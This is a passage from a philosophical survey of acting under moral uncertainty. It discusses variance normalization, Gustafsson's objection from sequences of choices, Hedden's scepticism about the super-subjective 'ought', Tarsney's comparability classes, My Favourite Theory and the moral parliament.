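Their other argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election if all the ways the others could vote are equally likely. Suppose an agent starts out completely ignorant of which theories are true, then raises her credence in one theory by a tiny amount p. On that theory, A is better than B by d. If B is currently ahead overall, the change puts A ahead only if B's lead is smaller than p/(1 − p) × d, which is roughly pd. The chance that the lead is this small is proportional to pd, and so to d. Summed over all pairs of options, the theory's chance of being decisive is proportional to the mean absolute difference in value between options, so giving theories equal voting power means equalizing that mean difference.

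This ignores how much a theory gains from being decisive. For utilitarianism, settling a decision about a pinprick matters far less than settling one about a million deaths. When the choice switches from B to A, the gain on the theory is d, so the expected gain is proportional to d × d. The sum of these squared differences over all pairs is proportional to the variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require the gain to be measured in the same normalized unit that the agent uses to make the decision. They prove that variance normalization is the only method that meets this requirement and gives every theory the same expected gain.

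The proof assumes that the agent's ignorance is symmetrical between options, and that the chance of having one option does not depend on which others she has. The second assumption is unrealistic, since someone who can tell a lie can usually also keep quiet. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance because it follows from what they consider the most natural version of each argument, and no other method has support from both. This is some evidence for variance, but in each case they had to choose the version that produces it.

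### How much depends on the prior?

Without weights on options, a theory's variance would depend on how finely one divides the options. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, one theory gives four options the values 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another gives them 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both have a variance of 54. If the agent notices two trivially different ways of taking the last option and counts them separately, the variances become 59.2 and about 66.2. They solve this by giving each option a weight. If the last option has a weight of 1/4, its two versions can share that weight, and the variances stay at 54.

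The weights can also determine whether variance normalization helps Sophie. Suppose that lying would save four lives, and let σ be the standard deviation of her utilitarian theory, counting each life as one unit. On the absolutist theory, a forbidden option is worse than a permitted one by at least two standard deviations. She may therefore lie only if 0.99 × 4/σ is more than 0.01 × 2, which requires σ to be below 198 lives.

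Suppose her prior gives probability w to a choice between the two extremes, ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. Even if all her other possible decisions have negligible stakes, σ is then 10 billion × √w. This is below 198 only if w is less than about 4 in ten quadrillion. If w is any higher, variance normalization also forbids the lie.

An unbounded theory, such as the total view, has a finite variance only if the prior's weights shrink quickly enough as the values grow. If the prior gives weight 1/2ⁿ to an option worth 1.5ⁿ lives, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the mean value is 3 lives but the variance is infinite.

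Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, also finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on her past priors. He endorses Marcus Pivato's complaint that the weights have no justification except that the method needs them. Weights also fail to solve a related problem for the narrow form. If the agent gains a genuinely new option that is exactly as good as an existing one on every theory, the two together have more weight than the original did alone, so the scale can still change.

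### What is the common scale for?

Sepielli objects that we owe fairness to people, not theories, so giving a theory little influence cannot be unfair to it. If a decision has low stakes on some theory, he argues, we should represent it that way. The strength of this objection depends on the purpose of normalization. Normalization might describe how theories really compare, or provide a workable scale for theories that have no true comparison. It might also limit the influence of theories with very high stakes, much as one might scale down the preferences of a person who wants everything intensely so that he does not outweigh everyone else. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not choose between these aims, and they disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare.

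MacAskill and colleagues argue that no measure of spread can describe true comparisons. Their main argument concerns what they call amplified theories. A theory is an amplified version of another if both give the same ratios between differences in value, but every difference is larger on the first.

In their example, Sophie first believes that the welfare of her family and friends matters more than that of strangers, and then comes to believe that everyone's matters equally. She might conclude that special relationships add no value, so her family matters less than she had thought. Or she might conclude that she has a special relationship with everyone, so strangers matter more. If a unit of welfare was originally worth 5 for her family and 1 for strangers, it is worth 1 for everyone on the first view and 5 on the second. The two views rank all options and gambles identically, so equalizing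 their variance, or any other measure of spread, erases the difference between them.

The difference could affect what she should do. Suppose she has 20% credence in one of these views and 80% in a theory on which a certain lie is wrong by 10 units. If the lie would give one unit of welfare to each of N people, MEC recommends lying when 0.2 × N × v is more than 0.8 × 10, where v is the value of a unit of welfare. The lie would have to benefit more than 40 people if v is 1, but only more than 8 if v is 5.

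Another of their examples is Meursault, who gradually loses his moral beliefs. He first decides that art has no value, then that other people's interests give him no reasons, and finally that even his own happiness is worthless. Less and less seems to be at stake for him. But if every theory must have the same spread, then each time he gives up one value, the remaining ones must count for more, and the total at stake stays the same until he gives up the last value, when it drops to nothing.

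Gustafsson replies that amplified theories bring back the original arbitrariness in another form. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't support any particular level of amplification, so he sees no reason to have more credence in one version than in another. This seems right for someone who considers utilitarianism in the abstract, but Sophie's reasons for giving up her old view can favour one version. She might, for instance, have given it up because she found it mysterious how a relationship could add value to anyone's welfare.

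MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless keep variance voting for theories that have no true comparison. There is no fact about which of these theories has the higher stakes, so normalization cannot misrepresent that fact. The agent still has to decide, and they think she should do so without favouring either theory. If some of her theories can be compared with one another, she rescales them as a group, which preserves the differences in stakes between them.

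### Sequences of choices

The 2020 book tentatively prefers the narrow form of variance voting, although two of its authors had defended the broad form in the article. MacAskill and colleagues think an agent can at least estimate the spread of the options in front of her, and that the narrow form copes better with the worry that a small credence in a theory with incomparable values could make all her options incomparable. They accept that her choices may then depend on which other options are available. An agent with cyclical preferences might seem open to exploitation, by trading A for B, B for C, and C for a slightly worse version of A. MacAskill and colleagues cite work by Arif Ahmed that denies this, but Gustafsson thinks a little foresight about later choices is enough to defeat Ahmed's reply.

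Gustafsson's own objection does not depend on a cycle. An agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and knows that a new argument will soon favour one of them. Whichever theory it favours, her credence in that theory will rise to 0.6. She will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other.

With only two options, narrow variance voting follows the theory with more credence, so she will take the risky option in either case. But if theory 1 is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will favour it, so the expected value of her plan on theory 1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always choosing the safe option would give her 4. The same is true on theory 2. Her plan is therefore worse on every theory she takes seriously, and this conclusion requires no comparison between the theories. Range normalization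 and the Borda rule lead to the same plan, and so does following the most likely theory, which Gustafsson had defended with Torpman in 2014. He also constructs a more complex case in which the stakes do not depend on which theory the new argument favours, and the narrow methods fail there as well.

The broad form escapes this objection as long as the prior stays fixed, because Gustafsson shows that MEC never leads to such a plan if the exchange rate between theories stays constant. If one unit on theory 1 is worth one on theory 2, the agent chooses the safe option both times. If it is worth ten, she takes the risk only when the argument favours theory 1, and her plan's expected value on that theory is 4.6, which is better than 4. But any constant exchange rate passes this test, even one picked at random, so passing it is no reason to equalize variance in particular.

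## Does the lack of a common scale mean that moral uncertainty should not guide action?

A constant exchange rate between moral theories prevents the self-defeating plan in Gustafsson's example, but an agent still needs a way to choose the rate. Hedden (2016) argues that there is no principled way to choose it, and that some moral theories don't fit MEC at any exchange rate. He tentatively suggests that we don't need a rule for acting under moral uncertainty.

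Hedden distinguishes three senses of "ought". Suppose your friend has a headache, and you have some pills that you have good reason to think are painkillers but that are in fact rat poison. What you objectively ought to do depends on how the world is, so you ought not to give your friend the pills. What you subjectively ought to do depends on your beliefs about the world, so you ought to give them. Your moral doubts affect neither. What you "super-subjectively" ought to do would depend on those doubts as well. MEC is a theory of this third "ought", and Hedden considers it, or some slight variant, the only serious candidate.

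### Working backwards from choices

Ross proposed defining comparisons between theories by their consequences for choice. In his example, someone is unsure whether a traditional moral theory or Peter Singer's is right, and is choosing between a veal cutlet and a veggie wrap. If the difference in value between the meals is a hundred times as large on Singer's theory, she should order the wrap if and only if her credence in that theory is above 1/101, or about 0.01. Conversely, if we judge that she should switch at a credence of 0.2, the difference must be four times as large on Singer's theory, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

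Hedden objects that this is circular, because MEC was supposed to tell an uncertain person what to do and now requires some of those answers first. He allows that it could still have a more modest use, extending our judgments about some cases to others and keeping them consistent. Stefan Riedener has proved that this is formally possible: if our judgments about uncertain agents and each moral theory's ranking satisfy certain axioms of decision theory, there is a choice of units on which MEC matches all the judgments.

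Hedden compares this to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi showed how to scale individuals' utilities so that their weighted sum reproduces a given ranking of outcomes for society. But utilitarians want to derive that ranking from individuals' preferences, so a method that requires it in advance doesn't help them. Similarly, Hedden has few intuitions about what morally uncertain people should do, except in extreme cases, so he mostly lacks the ranking that such a method would require. Ordinary decision theory is more useful because people already have many preferences for it to make consistent.

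MacAskill and colleagues describe a case that does produce a fairly clear intuition. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. She is sure that welfare should be added up. She has a credence of 0.5 that a chimpanzee's welfare has no moral value, and 0.5 that it matters as much as a human's.

| | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Value if only humans count | Value if both count equally |
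|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both theories, yet doing anything else seems reckless. Ross needs judgments of this kind, but this one barely constrains the scale. If one unit on the equal-value theory is worth λ units on the humans-only theory, splitting beats giving everything to Anne when 48λ > 1, and beats giving everything to Charlotte when 2λ < 49. Any λ between about 0.02 and 24.5 satisfies both conditions, and the top of that range is more than a thousand times the bottom.

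Riedener developed a fuller answer in a 2019 article on constructivism about comparisons. On this view, comparisons are the result of ideally reasonable deliberation about what to do when uncertain, and do not hold independently of it. If so, the fact that comparisons depend on judgments about choice is not an objection. But an agent who has no idea how to begin deliberating still has Hedden's problem.

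### Theories that do not fit

Many people think that giving large sums to charity is admirable but not required. Hedden imagines a theory that accepts the utilitarian ranking of outcomes but requires people to give only $1,000. If we plug the utilitarian values into MEC, someone who is certain of this theory must give away as much as possible, which is the wrong result.

We could instead try to work out the theory's values from what it permits. Consider three options: giving $1,000 online, giving it by post, which is slower, and keeping it. Suppose that giving is optional, but anyone who gives should choose the faster method if it costs no more. Keeping the money is then permissible whether the alternative is giving online or giving by post, which suggests that keeping it has the same value as each way of giving. But giving online is better than giving by post, so no set of numbers can represent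 the values of all three options.

Hedden adds that giving and keeping would need equal values, since otherwise MEC would require one of them. But then a tiny credence in a mild form of egoism, on which keeping the money is slightly better, would make MEC require the agent to keep it, even if she were almost certain that giving it away was admirable.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that MEC is about the strength of reasons, and that permissibility can depend on other things. On some accounts, for example, an act goes beyond duty because it is especially praiseworthy, even though the reasons for it are no stronger overall. If someone thinks the reasons for giving are stronger, MEC should reflect that, and a separate theory could determine what is permissible. This lets us assign values to all three options, but they do not supply the separate theory. They concede that what an uncertain agent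 may rationally do might differ from what is most appropriate.

They would probably accept Hedden's result about egoism in the simple case, since they think one should choose an option that is better on some theories and no worse on any. But most people should also have some credence in Singer's view that giving is required. At the time of the book, saving a child's life through an effective charity cost about $3,200. They think it would clearly be wrong to refuse to pay that much to spare a drowning child a one in ten chance of death. They infer that the stakes are at least ten times as high if Singer is right as if he is wrong. A credence of 0.1 in his view is then enough to make giving appropriate. Their intuition is much weaker if the chance is one in a hundred, so someone with a credence below 0.01 might be able to keep the money.

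Absolutism raises a different problem. Suppose that murdering someone is worse than the status quo, rescuing someone is better, and one must never risk committing murder. Hedden points out that every gamble between murder and rescue is then worse than the status quo, however unlikely the murder is. This violates Continuity, the axiom that some such gamble must be exactly as good as the status quo. We could drop the axiom and give murder a value of minus infinity, but then even a tiny credence in absolutism would outweigh every finite consideration.

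MacAskill and colleagues note that infinite values cause problems even when there is no moral uncertainty, for instance if there is a tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They suggest treating absolutism as a theory that only ranks options, so that the Borda rule applies and no infinities arise.

They also suggest that the trouble may come from choosing the wrong comparison. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain of utilitarianism, on which a life is worth 1 and the lie costs 0.01, but has a small credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If a life has the same value on both theories, the lie is infinitely bad on absolutism and he must not tell it. But we could hold the wrongness of a lie fixed instead, and say that on absolutism saving a life matters only for breaking ties. Measured in lies, telling this one is then better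 by 999 on utilitarianism and worse by 1 on absolutism. If Doug is unsure how to compare the theories, he should lie as long as his credence in this version of utilitarianism is more than 1/999 of his credence in absolutism. (The book's own table uses slightly different figures, which give 1/99.)

### Combining different rules

The authors therefore use different rules for different kinds of theory: MEC for theories that can be compared, variance voting for those that have numerical values but no common unit, and the Borda rule for those that only rank options. They think Kant's ethics only ranks options. Murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger.

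These rules are difficult to combine. Suppose an agent has a credence of 4/9 in theory 1, which only ranks the options, with A above B and B above C. She also has a credence of 2/9 in theory 2, which gives A, B and C the values 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in theory 3, which gives them 0, 10 and 20. Theories 2 and 3 are comparable, so it seems natural to combine them before bringing in theory 1. Together they favour C, and their combined credence of 5/9 outweighs theory 1's 4/9, so C wins. Now suppose she gives up theory 2, which leaves her with a credence of 4/7 in theory 1 and 3/7 in theory 3. Theory 1 now outweighs theory 3, so A wins, even though she has lost confidence in a theory on which A was best.

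MacAskill defended a procedure like this in 2010. The 2020 book tentatively replaces it with a single step, which scales theory 1's Borda scores to the same variance as the other theories' scores and then averages all the scores. In the example, A wins by 13.3 to 6.7 under the earlier procedure and by 11.4 to 8.6 under the new one.

The same kind of reversal can occur when the agent is also uncertain about facts. To avoid it, MacAskill and colleagues would average over facts and theories together, even if a theory has its own rule for risk, such as making the worst possible outcome as good as possible. They defend this by treating the response to risk as a matter of rationality, not morality. This is a real drawback, because it invites Hedden's complaint that forcing theories into one framework erases distinctions that are fundamental to some of them.

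### Do we need this "ought"?

If Hedden's final argument is right, these difficulties should not surprise or worry us. We need a subjective "ought" partly because we often have no way to find out the relevant facts, such as that the pills are poison. But if basic moral truths can be known by reasoning alone, as Hedden finds plausible, everyone can in principle know them, even if they are far from obvious.

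MacAskill and colleagues give a good reply using a mathematical example, a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. Anyone could work out the digit by reasoning, but someone who hasn't done so should have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7 and pay up to 10 cents for the bet. The digit is not a 7, but offering 10 cents was still reasonable. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that standard probability theory can't describe this state of mind, because it assigns every necessary truth a probability of 1.

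Another reason for having a subjective "ought" is that people need guidance. Hedden agrees that morally uncertain people often have reason to think further, but he suspects that hedging involves a kind of fetishism. Following the philosopher Michael Smith, he thinks that good people care directly about things like honesty and the welfare of their friends, whereas someone who hedges seems to care about minimizing wrongness as such.

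MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person can care both about wrongness itself and about particular things such as kindness and honesty. Some concern for wrongness is useful because coming to believe that an action is wrong should change what else she cares about. Someone can also hedge without this concern, if she cares directly about kindness and honesty but is unsure which matters more. Brian Weatherson, who had earlier raised the fetishism objection, allows that one can reasonably avoid an act because it might be cowardly. Sepielli made a similar point in 2016.

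They also imagine that Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, explaining what she will believe about chimpanzees after long reflection. It seems obvious that she should buy it, yet both of her theories imply that it would be best to give the whole drug to the right patient and keep the $5. Hedden could reply that if only humans count and Susan would otherwise split the drug, then even on the true theory it is better to spend $5 to stop her. This reply does not help if there is no letter and she has to act now. On Hedden's view, she then ought to give the whole drug to one patient, though she has no idea which.

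Finally, ignorance of facts often excuses people from blame, but whether moral ignorance does is more controversial. Elizabeth Harman argues that people who yell at women outside abortion clinics are blameworthy even if they formed their moral beliefs responsibly. MacAskill and colleagues reply that Susan has done her best to work out what is right, and would deserve blame if she ignored how serious each possible wrong was. Their reply does not answer Hedden's further argument that an excuse doesn't require its own "ought". A brutal upbringing may excuse a violent man, for example, but there is no sense in which he ought to have been violent.

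They do explain what the disputed "ought" could be. A morally conscientious person prefers doing right to doing wrong, and cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than minor ones. Decision theory can then be used to work out what it is rational for her to do, given those preferences and her credences. One could accept this and still agree with Hedden that what people ought to do, "in any moral sense of ought", does not depend on their moral beliefs. But Hedden also denies that it depends on them in any other normatively interesting sense, and Susan's case counts against that second claim.

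A further worry is that people may also be uncertain about maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), and so need another rule for that uncertainty, then another for uncertainty about that rule, without end. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that anyone is uncertain at infinitely many levels, and note that every rule must apply to some people who do not believe it. Tarsney adds that the problem does not arise for an agent who considers only theories that share the same rule for uncertainty, since that agent has no doubt about the rule.

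### How far does incomparability reach?

Tarsney gives the most direct reply to the argument that people should never hedge because some theories cannot be compared. Values can be impossible to compare even when someone is certain which moral theory is true. She may have to choose between volunteering for a war and caring for a sick relative, and believe that duties to country and family have no common measure. Factual uncertainty can have a similar effect. In the Pasadena game, a gamble devised by Harris Nover and Alan Hájek, the possible gains and losses have no well-defined average, so it's unclear how playing compares with not playing.

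Nobody concludes from such cases that investors shouldn't try to maximize their expected returns. Tarsney argues that it would be just as absurd to stop Clara from weighing pleasure against beauty because utilitarianism and Kantianism cannot be compared. If we need a special rule for incomparable values, we should use it wherever they occur, whether the uncertainty is moral or factual. This defeats the general argument against hedging, but Tarsney leaves open whether hedging is possible between very different theories.

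Tarsney tentatively suggests a two-level procedure for cases where some moral theories can't be compared with others. An agent would first hedge within each comparability class, meaning a group of theories that can be compared with one another. She would then use some other method to choose between classes, such as following the one she finds most credible. For example, she could weigh several forms of consequentialism against one another before deciding whether to act on consequentialism or on an absolutist theory.

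The earlier three-theory example is also a problem for this proposal. If theories 2 and 3 form one class and theory 1 another, the agent follows the larger class and chooses C. If she then gives up theory 2, she switches to theory 1 and chooses A.

MacAskill and colleagues go further than Tarsney and defend a general account of what makes comparisons true. They begin with ordinary remarks, such as that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. A sceptic could say that stealing has only risen in Laura's ranking of wrongs, perhaps from below lying to above it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a ranking alone would not explain why it seems sensible to avoid factory-farmed chicken even if eating it is probably fine. This reply isn't decisive, because the broad form of variance voting could recommend the same caution even if no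 such comparison were true.

They also reject the argument that a comparison must be wrong if it lets one theory dominate, as the total view did in Hedden's example. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The enormous stakes were no reason to think that destroying the planet would be less bad than it seemed. Likewise, if the stakes are higher on one moral theory, the calculation should reflect that.

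This still leaves the problem that the unit is arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues respond by borrowing from a debate about physical quantities. Some philosophers think that facts about mass are ultimately facts about how objects compare with one another. If so, a world in which everything had twice the mass would be no different from ours. Others, including Brent Mundy, think each object has a mass of its own that explains these comparisons, so the doubled world would be different. MacAskill and colleagues take the second view of choiceworthiness, holding that each option has a certain amount of it and that these amounts can be compared across worlds in which different moral theories are true. Two theories with the same ranking can therefore differ in how much is at stake.

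They think this view also explains ordinary claims such as "this is better than I thought". The view requires abstract moral properties, but they think someone who already believes in moral facts has little reason to object to that. They accept that the view holds only if choiceworthiness is this kind of property, so someone who doubts that it is may still have theories she can't compare.

It also does not establish which comparisons are true. Each possible unit gives a distinct theory, and on this account we should divide our credence among these theories using the ordinary methods of ethics. For the total and average views, we need credences about the multiplier k. Suppose someone has equal credence in the two views, and thinks k is equally likely to be 1 or 12 billion. The average is about 6 billion, so in Hedden's example she should favour the policy if it would raise the population above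 18 billion. But if she also has a 1% credence that k is 12 trillion, this alone raises the threshold by about 120 billion. There is now a fact about the value of k, but her decision depends heavily on credences that she has little basis for choosing.

### Deciding without comparisons

The simplest alternative is My Favourite Theory, the rule that one should act on the theory in which one has the most credence. It needs no common unit, but MacAskill and colleagues object that what it recommends depends on how we count theories. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, on which she should kill one person to save ten, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it. Under the rule, she should kill. But if she then realizes that her credence in utilitarianism is split evenly between two slightly different versions, each has only 0.3, so the theory that forbids killing becomes her favourite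 and she should follow it instead.

Gustafsson and Torpman propose counting two theories as one only if the agent is certain that they will never differ on what to do. On this criterion, she could have a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 forms of prioritarianism that differ only in rare cases. She would then have to follow utilitarianism, because it has her highest credence, even when all 98 forms of prioritarianism conflicted with it. Gustafsson later suggested grouping comparable theories, as in Tarsney's procedure. This helps only if the 98 forms are comparable.

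One could avoid counting theories by choosing the option most likely to be permissible. This rule works in the case of the 98 theories, but not in Susan's. Splitting the drug is certainly wrong in her case, so neither this rule nor My Favourite Theory would allow it.

A parliament of imagined delegates could reach the compromise. Toby Newberry and Ord proposed in 2021 that an agent should imagine delegates for each moral theory, in proportion to her credence in it, and do what they would decide. In the version they favour, the delegates can bargain before a vote in which each option's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the votes. Half of Susan's delegates would represent each theory. Without a deal, the whole drug has an equal chance of going to either patient. On the humans-only theory, this gamble is worth 25 and splitting the drug is worth 49. On the equal-value theory,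 the gamble is worth 75 and splitting is worth 98. Both groups of delegates would therefore agree to split the drug, and they would not need to know how the two theories' units compare.

However, a parliament that bargains over each decision separately can fail Gustafsson's test, in which a new argument is about to favour one of two theories. The delegates of the favoured theory would vote for the risky option and the others for the safe one. On either theory, this plan has an expected value of 3.64, while always choosing the safe option is worth 4. The delegates could avoid the loss by agreeing on the safe option before they heard the argument, but they would then have to bargain over future decisions as well as present ones.
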